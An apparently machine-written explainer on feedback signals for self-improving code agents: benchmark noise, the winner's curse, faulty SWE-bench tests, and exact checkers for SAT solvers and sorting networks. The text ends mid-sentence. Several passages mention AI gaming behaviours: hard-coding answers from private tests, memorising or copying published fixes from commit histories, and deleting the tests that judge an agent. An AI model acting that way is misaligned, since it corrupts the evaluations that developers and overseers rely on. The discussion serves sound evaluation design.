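# Independent verifiers as the feedback signal for self-improving code agents

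## How a code agent improves itself and what feedback it needs

A self-improving code agent is a program built around a large language model that writes and edits software. It tries over many rounds to improve a program, often its own source code. The language model usually isn't retrained between rounds, but the *agent harness* changes. The harness is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model open files, run commands and decide when to stop. Each round produces a proposed change, and most published systems judge whether it helped by a benchmark score, the share of a fixed sample of programming tasks that the agent solves. A *verifier*, a separate check on each proposed change, can sometimes replace the benchmark, depending in large part on which program the agent is trying to improve.

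### One turn of the loop

An agent might be asked to speed up a sorting routine. A control program keeps a stock of earlier versions, initially just the original, and picks one as the parent. The agent reads the parent's code and logs of how it ran, then proposes an edit, such as using merge sort instead of the slow method for long lists. The control program runs the edited routine in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a broken program can do little damage. The routine is judged on whether the lists are still in order and how long the sorting took. An *acceptance rule* uses these results to decide whether to keep or discard the new version, and the loop starts again from the current stock. The proposed version is called the *candidate*, and the accepted version it would replace is the *incumbent*.

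Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the cycle into four stages: diagnose failures, propose edits, validate, and deploy. They treat it as an outer loop around the inner loop in which an agent works through a single task turn by turn. This nesting makes these systems compute-intensive, because when the candidate is itself an agent, validating it once means running the inner loop from start to finish on every task in the sample.

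In the sorting example, the agent improves an *artifact*, a program it produces that is separate from the agent itself. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for new algorithms, also improve artifacts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies this kind of program discovery as automated research and puts agents that evolve their own harness in a separate category. For those agents, the candidate is a new version of the agent, perhaps one whose editing tool replaces a single line instead of rewriting the whole file.

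The loop works almost the same way in both cases, but the judging differs. A developer can specify what a sorting routine must do before seeing any candidates, but can say only that a coding agent should solve the programming tasks it will meet later, most of which don't exist yet. Improving the harness is attractive because gains may compound. A harness is code, so an agent that has become better at coding may also be better at making the next edit to itself, whereas a faster sorting routine doesn't change the agent that wrote it.

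### Verdicts and scores

A *specification* states what a correct result must satisfy. For sorting, the output must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times, and be in non-decreasing order. A verifier (or checker) is a procedure that tests one candidate against the specification and returns a verdict, or a measured value such as a running time. A simple verifier for sorting would run the candidate on 1,000 random lists and check both conditions on each output.

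Such a checker can make two kinds of error. If none of the 1,000 lists contains a repeated number, a candidate that drops duplicates passes, which is a *false accept*. Or suppose the task is to sort customer records by age, and the checker compares the candidate's output, record by record, with that of the old routine. The specification doesn't set the order of two customers of the same age, so a correct candidate may list them the other way round and fail, which is a *false reject*. If the agent submits 40 bad candidates and the checker passes 2, the false-accept rate *a* is 2/40, or 5%. If it also submits 10 good ones and the checker fails 1, the false-reject rate *r* is 10%. A false reject wastes a round, while a falsely accepted candidate can become the incumbent on which later rounds build.

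A verifier is *independent* when the agent under judgment did not write it, cannot change it and cannot influence it except by submitting a candidate. If the agent had chosen the 1,000 lists itself, it could have overlooked duplicates in both the routine and its test. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers with soundness guarantees, and call learned or prompted evaluators without such guarantees "judges". The broader sense is more practical here because test suites are the most common verifiers in this field, and an ordinary test suite guarantees nothing about inputs it leaves out.

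They do it inside benchmarks too. SWE-bench, probably the best-known coding benchmark, consists of real issues that programmers reported on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes it as a standardized suite of issues and repositories with test-based validation. Each task comes with its own tests, and those tests are a verifier: they take one patch and return pass or fail. So a benchmark is a collection of per-task verifiers, and the difference lies in what one infers from their output. The notation of Shah and Kathrotia makes this easy to see. Write *h* for a harness, *x* for a task, *τ* for the record of the agent's run on it, and $R_x(\tau)$ for the task's verifier, which returns 1 or 0. What the developer of an agent wants to raise is

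$$J(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[R_x(\tau)],$$

the average verdict over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of tasks that the agent might face. (Their full version adds a ceiling on running cost and a requirement that the new harness do no worse on held-out tasks.) Nobody can compute *J*. A benchmark with *n* tasks supplies an estimate of it,

$$\hat{J}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{x_i}(\tau_i).$$

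The estimate is affected by any false accepts and false rejects from the individual verifiers, and also by sampling error, since it uses only *n* tasks. The sorting routine doesn't require the second step of estimating from a sample, because the developer only wanted the verdict on the candidate.

A checker that tests a sorting program on 1,000 lists is also sampling, because infinitely many lists exist, so the line between the two cases is less sharp than the definitions suggest. But the specification of sorting determines the right answer for every list, so more tests or a mathematical proof can narrow the gap between passing the check and being correct, limited only by the effort spent. Being "good at unseen programming tasks" has no comparable specification, so it can't be proved in the same way.

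### From proof to benchmark evidence

The first rigorous design for a self-rewriting program required a proof before each rewrite. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates pairs, each containing a program that would rewrite the machine and an attempted proof. It executes the rewrite only after proving that doing so now yields higher utility than leaving the code unchanged, a statement Schmidhuber calls a target theorem.

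In this comparison, leaving the code alone includes the option of continuing the search and finding a better rewrite later, so a proof of the target theorem also shows that waiting would be no better than rewriting now. From this Schmidhuber derives that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and utility function, so the machine can't get stuck in a local maximum.

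If the Gödel Machine's axioms are true, *a*, its rate of accepting bad changes, is zero, because the proof searcher has no instruction that could insert an incorrect theorem. But *r*, its rate of rejecting good changes, is very high. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some real improvements cannot be proved, and Schmidhuber adds that a realistic machine cannot benefit from an improvement whose usefulness it fails to prove within its time and memory. For a program built on a language model, this second limit would probably rule out nearly every change.

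That is roughly why Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up requiring proof. They argue that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can formally prove that a change to an AI system will be beneficial. For example, even the seemingly obvious benefit of a tool for running tests depends on how the coding agent's underlying model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their system, the DGM, therefore tries each change and measures the result on a benchmark.

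The DGM begins with one simple agent, which has a tool for shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. It keeps an archive of agents and draws parents from it at random, with weights. An agent that solves a fraction *α* of its benchmark tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

A childless agent scoring 50% has a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four working children. A childless agent scoring 20% has a weight of about 0.05, so weak versions keep a real chance of being tried again. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's logs from a task it failed and describes one general improvement in the form of a GitHub issue. The parent implements that issue in its own code to produce the child. Zhang and colleagues also gave o1 the benchmark's private tests at this step.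 They acknowledge that an agent could in principle exploit this by hard-coding solutions, but report finding no sign of it when they inspected the logs and modifications by hand.

The DGM scores each child on SWE-bench in stages because full runs are costly. The child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to establish that it can still edit a codebase; only about half of the generated agents could. Those that pass attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to 200 tasks. Regardless of its score, a child enters the archive if it passes a check that it compiles and can still edit code. Its benchmark score then determines how often it becomes a parent. The DGM therefore already uses a pass/fail verifier to admit individual agents and a benchmark to rank them.

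After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had filtered for solvability. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score on a 50-task sample rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. These full-benchmark scores are more reliable because the loop had selected the best agent using the smaller sample. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

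Their comparison runs help to show where the gain came from. When the original agent made every edit, the best SWE-bench score was still 39.0%. When each new agent replaced the last, with no archive to go back to, the best score was 23.0%. On these figures, 19 of the 30 points were available without improved agents making the edits, and the archive mattered more than this self-reference did. The gains carried over unevenly to other models. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5% when Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 19.0% for the initial agent with the same model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained little more than a point over its starting version with either of the two Claude models they tried.

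This approach assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state openly, that a higher coding score indicates a better coder and that a better coder is better at modifying itself. The assumption is plausible, but it is also the weak point, which is why a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, starts from doubts about whether an agent's own score predicts the quality of its descendants.

### SICA, Hyperagents and the position in late 2026

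At about the same time, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built SICA, in which the best agent so far always does the editing. SICA ranks agents by a weighted sum of benchmark score (half the weight), cost (a quarter) and speed (a quarter). On a fixed random set of 50 questions from SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 17% to 53% over a run of 15 rounds that cost about $7,000. The score fluctuated along the way, from 47% at round 9 to 27% at round 13 and 53% one round later. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying reasoning model was already strong, the loop produced little improvement.

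In both systems, humans still set part of the improvement procedure. In the DGM, the most visible such part is the fixed prompt that tells o1 how to diagnose a failure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this part editable too by merging the agent that solves tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one program that can rewrite all of itself. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain comparable to the DGM's. The system also worked outside coding. On held-out tasks in predicting whether conferences accepted a paper, its score rose from 0 to 71%, though the starting agent scored zero because it failed to answer in the required format. When the team moved the evolved change-proposing component to a new field, grading olympiad mathematics, it produced agents that scored about 0.62 within 50 rounds, while the original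 component produced almost nothing. The main experiments still kept evaluation and parent selection fixed, a restriction that other work, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, revisits. The paper states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

By late 2026 the models are far stronger, and the harness has become the usual target for improvement. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 49-line harness and let the model rewrite it over five rounds, using tasks from five benchmarks. On held-out tasks, the final harness scored about 5 points higher than the original and matched Codex, the production harness OpenAI's engineers built for the same family of models. Three independent runs gave closely matching results. On five further benchmarks the average gain was about 12.5 points, but most of it came from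 one benchmark. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna ended with a lower score than it started with. The acceptance rule allowed this because it required a new version to run, stay within a budget of added lines and change only the harness, but not to score higher. The agent received the scores as information for its next edit. Xu is a single independent researcher, and the Luna result is worth replicating by a second team.

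Other groups decide whether to accept a change based partly on the score or a reviewer. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a loop that edits only the harness, not the model, and splits its tasks into a held-in and a held-out set. According to Shah and Kathrotia, an edit must improve results on the held-in set without worsening them on the held-out set. *Ouroboros* (2026) reports a self-modifying agent whose changes are reviewed by language models. The paper claims record results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and parity with leading coding harnesses on SWE-bench Pro. It also acknowledges that the reviewers can share the agent's blind spots, that leaked reference solutions and defective tasks affect SWE-bench Pro, and that its deployment study follows a single lineage of agents.

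The gains in these 2026 reports look smaller than the original DGM's 30 points, but the comparison is rough because the benchmarks are harder and the starting models much better. The source of the feedback signal has changed less. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study bounded improvement, in which a system improves as measured by a fixed external evaluator.

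## What a benchmark score can and cannot tell the loop

For a self-improving code agent, that fixed evaluator is usually a benchmark. No specification defines what makes a coding agent better, but anyone can collect a few hundred real issues and count how many an agent resolves. The count works for any kind of edit, such as a new tool, a rewritten prompt or a different retry rule, and nobody has to predict how the edit will help. Because the count covers many tasks, it can also expose an edit that fixes one kind of failure but causes another.

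Benchmarks also allow comparisons between systems, which a checker for one program can't provide. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety runs every model with the same setup on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to programs that improve agents, using 105 trials on five benchmarks in which a coding agent had to improve another agent's harness. Claude Code raised average performance by 3% without VeRO's tools and by 8% when it could use them to read execution traces and return to earlier versions. Performance improved on tasks involving tool use but hardly changed on tasks that mostly need reasoning.

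### Noise and the luckiest candidate

A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks, so it varies by chance. For an agent that would solve a share *p* of all possible tasks, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. On the 60-task subsets that several papers use to save money, it is about 6.5 points.

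Selection makes this worse, because a loop favours the agents with the highest scores. Suppose it produces 80 agents that each solve half of all tasks, and scores each on its own random sample of 200. The scores roughly follow a normal curve around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3.54 points. The highest of 80 draws from a normal curve is on average 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring agent looks 2.43 × 3.54 ≈ 8.6 points better than it is, and the loop reports a score near 59% without having made any progress. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It could easily explain a rise of 5 points, though not one of 30 like the DGM's.

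Real loops usually score candidates on the same tasks, which changes the arithmetic. Tasks that two agents both solve, or both fail, cancel out of the comparison, and only the tasks on which they differ add noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive how far the measured gain of the best of *K* candidates exceeds its real gain, on average, when the loop hasn't used the task set before:

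$$\text{overstatement} = (1-\rho)\,m_K\sqrt{s^2+\frac{v}{n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{s^2}{s^2+v/n}.$$

Here $m_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws (2.43 for 80), *s* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, and *v* is half the per-task variance of the difference between two candidates' results. *ρ* is the fraction of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real. If the 80 candidates are equally good and any two of them disagree on 20% of tasks, then *s* = 0 and *v* = 0.1, and the overstatement drops from 8.6 points to 5.4. With the same *v* and *s* = 2 points, the winner leads the average candidate by about 7.3 points, of which 3.2 are real.

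When agents are compared on a shared set of tasks, selection starts to fit those tasks. An agent may win because its habits happen to suit these 200 issues. Running the same issues again won't reveal this, since the agent does solve them more often, so the check requires new tasks. To measure the effect of reuse, Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites per round, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the incumbent on a fixed set. They then compared the final scores with accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. The loop's own score was 13 to 20 points too high with a selection set of 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The instructions began as a single sentence, and the tasks included classifying questions and solving school mathematics, so the size of the error may differ for agent harnesses, but reusing tasks for selection should still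 inflate their scores.

Sometimes the score rises on the problems used to select edits but falls on held-out ones. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run of SkillOpt, a program that edits written guidance for a model, on a question-answering benchmark. SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits, and the selection score rose from 0.620 to 0.776 while the score on held-out questions fell by 3.2 points. In the same paper, a different optimizer's gain in mathematics mostly carried over, with 6.0 points on the selection set and 4.4 on held-out problems.

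A lucky score can also stop a loop from improving. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that three harnesses scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when the loop accepted them, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when remeasured. In another run, one accepted outlier raised the acceptance threshold so much that the loop rejected the next eight candidates, though all of them scored within noise of the incumbent.

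### What an agent's score says about its descendants

Even a noise-free score would measure only how well an agent solves tasks now. A loop that chooses parents needs an estimate of how good the agent's descendants will become, and both the DGM and SICA are designed on the assumption that the score is a fair guide to this. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and built a system, the HGM, based on what they found.

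They borrow the word *clade* from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade once the search has used up its budget. With *h* again standing for one version of the agent,

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},h)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B\sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},h)}\Big[\max_{h'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,h)}U(h')\Big].$$

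Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current family tree of versions, *π* is the rule by which the search picks its next step, and $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree at the end if the search modifies *h* now. $C(\mathcal{T}_B,h)$ is the clade of *h* in that final tree, and *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. This form assumes that the search can recognize the best agent at the end. Wang and colleagues prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel Machine, provided that only the final agent counts, trials are repeatable, proofs use none of the budget and every self-modification uses one unit of it.

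Nobody has exact knowledge of CMP, so the HGM estimates it by pooling all results in the clade so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(h)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in the clade of } h}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade of } h}.$$

Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 4 and 5 of 10, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its two children solved 7 each. A is ahead on its own score, 60% to 40%, but B is ahead on the pooled estimate, 18 of 30 to 15 of 30, so the HGM is more likely to build on B. For each agent, the HGM draws a random value from a distribution around the pooled estimate, using a wider distribution when there are fewer results, and then modifies the agent with the highest draw.

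To test the old assumption, Wang and colleagues took the finished family trees and recorded the best score among each agent's descendants. For SICA and the DGM, they correlated this with the agent's own score, and for the HGM, they correlated it with the pooled estimate. To avoid circularity, they excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from the pooled estimate. They also started all three systems from the same agent and compared the final agents after 800 task evaluations.

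| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with best descendant, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Final score, SWE-bench Verified (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| CPU-hours, SWE-bench Verified | hit repeated errors | 1,231 | 517 |
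| CPU-hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

A correlation of 0.44 means that an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in what its descendants achieve. This is a weak link, though the true one is probably somewhat stronger, because noise in small-sample scores pulls correlations towards zero. The table's correlations also give more weight to agents with more evaluations. Without the weights, the HGM's lead over SICA on SWE-bench is smaller, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.44. The final scores of the HGM and the DGM on SWE-bench differ by only two tasks out of 60.

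A larger run gives better evidence that the HGM's agents improve. After 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score had risen from 53.2% to 61.4%. On SWE-bench Lite tasks that the loop had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, against 34.8% for its ancestor, so roughly two thirds of the gain carried over. Transfer to a less similar benchmark seems less reliable. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran the HGM with a newer model, and its agent rose from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot but fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the 27-point gain on Polyglot came with no visible improvement on SWE-bench Pro. The paper's own variant, which also learns from comparisons between agents, gained 10 points on the SWE-bench Pro subset.

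A verifier wouldn't remove this mismatch, because a verdict that one candidate is correct gives no more information about its descendants than a score does. The HGM still uses benchmark results, and its lesson is about which parent to choose.

### Faulty tests

The verdicts on individual tasks are often wrong, though all the statistics so far assume they are correct. SWE-bench judges an agent's patch with the tests that programmers wrote for their own fix of the issue. In one task from the scikit-learn library, the issue reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the maintainers settled on in a discussion the agent never sees, so a correct fix with any other wording fails, which is a false reject.

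For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. Three developers judged each task and one objection was enough to flag it, so the 61.1% is probably too high. OpenAI called the filter overzealous. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench.

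Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once judged the error rate of the filtered set relatively low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that appears nowhere in the description, and in 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had asked for. Because OpenAI picked these tasks for their difficulty, the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty.

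OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision found 200 of its 731 public tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review found 249. OpenAI summarizes this as about 30%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem engineers chose most often was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, while the agents put the share at 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken ones.

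Models may pass benchmark tasks because they have memorized the answers. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included information from the release notes that named a required parameter.

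A benchmark fault that affects two versions of an agent equally doesn't change which one scores higher, so it doesn't mislead a loop that only compares one version with the next. But an edit that changes how the agent does on faulty tasks can mislead it. For example, an edit that makes the agent search a project's history for the published fix would raise the score, and the loop would keep it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from commit histories.

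### Saturation and cost

Faulty tasks matter more as agents get better. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit. If no agent could legitimately pass the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 84%. That is 3 points above the record, a gap within the noise of a 200-task sample. A loop like the DGM also gets its ideas for edits from failed tasks, but many of a strong agent's remaining failures are on tasks where its work was fine. Moving to a newer benchmark helps only for a limited time, since the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

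More tasks would reduce the noise, but each one requires a full run of the agent. Wang and colleagues used cheaper models and 60-task subsets to compare three systems for about $5,000, well below the $22,000 for a single DGM run. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, 200 evaluations and 24 edits on SWE-bench took 93 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or about 25 minutes per step. Suppose an edit raises the score by 2 points and changes the result on 20% of tasks. The standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{0.2/n}$, so reducing it to 1 point takes 2,000 tasks, four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. At 25 minutes per task, evaluating one candidate would take five weeks.

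Averaging repeated attempts at each task reduces the effect of the agent's own randomness on the score, but not the effect of which tasks were chosen. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that improve harnesses, averages three attempts per test case, which triples the cost. The money might also be better spent elsewhere. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which evolving a harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than running the original agent more times on the same budget.

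### The tests are verifiers too

Checking each candidate directly can avoid sampling tasks, and often most of the cost, but it doesn't avoid faulty tests. Some of the faults found in the audits were in vague or misleading task descriptions, but many were in the tests, which are themselves verifiers. A test that requires one function name rejects good code whether its result is averaged with others or used alone. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a loop takes its verifier's verdicts as they are, so it optimizes for any flaw in the verifier. It cites an audit in which 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong patches, even after the benchmark's screening.

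A mistake can do more harm in a lone checker than in one of a benchmark's many tests. A bad test for one task in 500 can move a benchmark score by at most 0.2 percentage points, while a gap in the only checker for a sorting routine can let through a routine that loses data. But the routine's developer has only one specification to get right, and can give it all the attention that OpenAI's reviewers had to divide among 1,699 tasks.

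## Deciding whether a checker can replace the benchmark

A developer who wants to drop the benchmark has to know whether the project is more like the sorting routine, where one specification defines correctness, or more like a general coding agent, which has no such specification. Answering five questions about the planned checker is usually enough to tell.

1. *Does the checker test the same thing that the loop improves?* If the loop improves a sorting routine and the checker runs that routine, a pass is a verdict on the finished product. If the loop improves an agent and the checker tests the agent's patches, each verdict is about one patch. The developer must average many of them to learn anything about the agent, and that average is a benchmark score again.

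2. *Does a pass, together with any measured quantity such as running time, cover what the developer wants?* A loop can trade away whatever the check leaves out. If it selects sorting routines for correct output and speed, the winner may use ten times as much memory. The developer can add memory to the measurements, but only after thinking of it.

3. *Is the check cheap and repeatable enough to run on every candidate?* A one-hour check takes 1,000 hours on 1,000 candidates. Repeatability matters because of the winner's curse: if a program's timing varies by 3% from run to run and a typical edit gains 1%, the fastest candidate is mostly the luckiest.

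4. *Does it show partial progress, or only pass and fail?* Suppose an improvement takes two steps, the second building on the first, and the model gets each step right in one attempt out of 100. A checker that passes only the complete change makes the loop wait about 10,000 attempts for both at once. If the score also rises after the first step, the loop can keep that step and look for the next, which takes about 200 attempts in all.

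5. *Can the developer keep it out of the agent's reach?* An agent that can edit the test file can pass by deleting the tests, and a loop that rewards passes will keep that edit.

If all five answers are yes, the checker can replace the benchmark. If the checker tests the right thing but covers only part of what the developer wants, it can still block bad changes in every round. The developer should then also run a benchmark at intervals, say after every tenth accepted change, to catch losses that the checker misses. A checker that only blocks changes doesn't need to show partial progress. But if the checker tests something other than what the loop improves, or if the agent can tamper with it, it can't replace the benchmark. The developer then has to use the benchmark to evaluate candidates, and a sound checker can at most avoid running it on broken ones.

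The answers differ between typical projects like a sorting network (a fixed sequence of compare-and-swap steps), a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true) and a numerical kernel (a small routine for heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying matrices).

| | Sorting network | SAT solver | Numerical kernel | Agent harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests what the loop improves? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only its code or single patches |
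| Covers what the developer wants? | Yes, with the number of steps | Correct answers yes, speed only on a sample | Only on the inputs tested and timed | No |
| Cheap and repeatable? | Yes, up to about 30 inputs | Yes for answers, costly for speed | Yes, if timing noise is small | Yes, for the code alone |
| Shows partial progress? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in running time | No |
| Out of the agent's reach? | Easily | Easily | With some care | Harder, since the agent rewrites its own tools |
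| Outcome | Replaces the benchmark | Replaces it for correctness | Blocks bad changes, benchmark at intervals | Cannot replace it |

### Sorting networks and SAT solvers

Each step of a sorting network compares the values at two fixed positions and swaps them if they are out of order. Designers want as few steps as possible. To prove that a network sorts every list, a checker only has to try every list of zeros and ones. If the network gets any list wrong, some larger value ends up ahead of a smaller one. Replacing every value at least as large as that larger value with 1, and the rest with 0, gives a list of zeros and ones that the network also gets wrong. For 16 inputs, the checker therefore needs only $2^{16}$ = 65,536 lists. The verdict and the step count are both exact and repeatable. The method becomes impractical for large networks, since 60 inputs would need about $10^{18}$ lists,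 or 36 years at a billion lists per second.

A SAT solver takes a formula built from true/false variables and looks for an assignment that makes the whole formula true. For "(x or y) and (not x or y)", setting y to true works. When the solver finds an assignment, a checker substitutes it into the formula. When the solver reports that none exists, the checker needs a proof. Modern solvers can write one in the DRAT format, as a list of steps that ends in a contradiction, and a separate program can confirm each step. Neither check depends on how the solver reached its answer, so an agent can rewrite the solver freely.

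Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, built a loop around these checks at NVIDIA. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers of the 2024 SAT Competition and used Claude models to plan and write changes across whole repositories of C and C++ code. Each new version first had to compile and get through 115 easy formulas. It then ran on past competition problems with known answers, where a single wrong answer or invalid proof failed it. Versions that passed went on to a speed test on the 400 problems of the 2024 competition, which took about an hour on 800 processor nodes.

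The loop ran for 70 rounds. Its three best solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 competition, none of which the loop had used for feedback. In the same runs, that year's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The team made this comparison itself, on faster hardware than the competition's, so the result is not an official placing. The winner had solved 327 problems in the competition, and the leading human-designed solvers finished in the same order both times. During the loop, the checks removed four versions that gave wrong answers or invalid proofs and 11 that crashed on some problems. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

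Yu and colleagues could time their solvers only on a sample of problems, and the choice of score changed what improved. While the feedback was mainly the number of problems solved, the solvers got better at proving that formulas have no solution. The team waited until after round 33 to add a penalized average running time, so that the agent wouldn't resort to odd tricks to improve it. The gains then shifted to formulas that have a solution. So a developer of SAT solvers can drop the benchmark for correctness, but still needs new problems now and then to check whether the speed carries over.

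Other groups have reached similar results. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes AutoModSAT, a second solver that a language model helped to evolve. Its reported assignments and proofs all passed validation. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) concludes that the approach is most convincing when a loop combines automatic compilation, correctness checks and performance measurements.

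Exact checking can require more of the candidate, however, because the solver has to produce the proof. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent wrote a solver from scratch for SMT, an extension of SAT to richer formulas. On one class of problems, this solver solved nearly as many as established solvers. The hardest part was getting it to produce proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts. This took significant human guidance, and proof production still fails on some problems.

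### How AlphaEvolve evaluates programs

The widest range of results from this kind of loop comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs the program and returns one or more numbers to maximize. Two Gemini models propose edits to earlier programs, a fast one for many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. A database stores the results and is designed to keep a variety of programs available for further edits, as well as the best ones. For a mathematical problem, the evaluation function is usually very simple. If the aim is to find the largest graph with some property, the function runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns the graph's size.

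Evaluation can run in stages. The user sets test cases of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. If the first stage takes one minute and removes 90% of candidates, and the full test takes an hour, then evaluating 1,000 candidates takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000. The drawback is that a candidate that does badly on small cases but would do well on large ones is removed early. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, while its predecessor FunSearch used millions, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. FunSearch's evaluations had to finish within 20 minutes on a single processor.

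For qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, the user can have a language model grade candidates and add the grade to the other scores. This makes the system more flexible, but the grade is less exact than the other checks.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Applying a method that Strassen published in 1969 to blocks of the matrices takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, for matrices with complex entries. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. A method with *k* multiplications that can be applied in this way corresponds to a solution of

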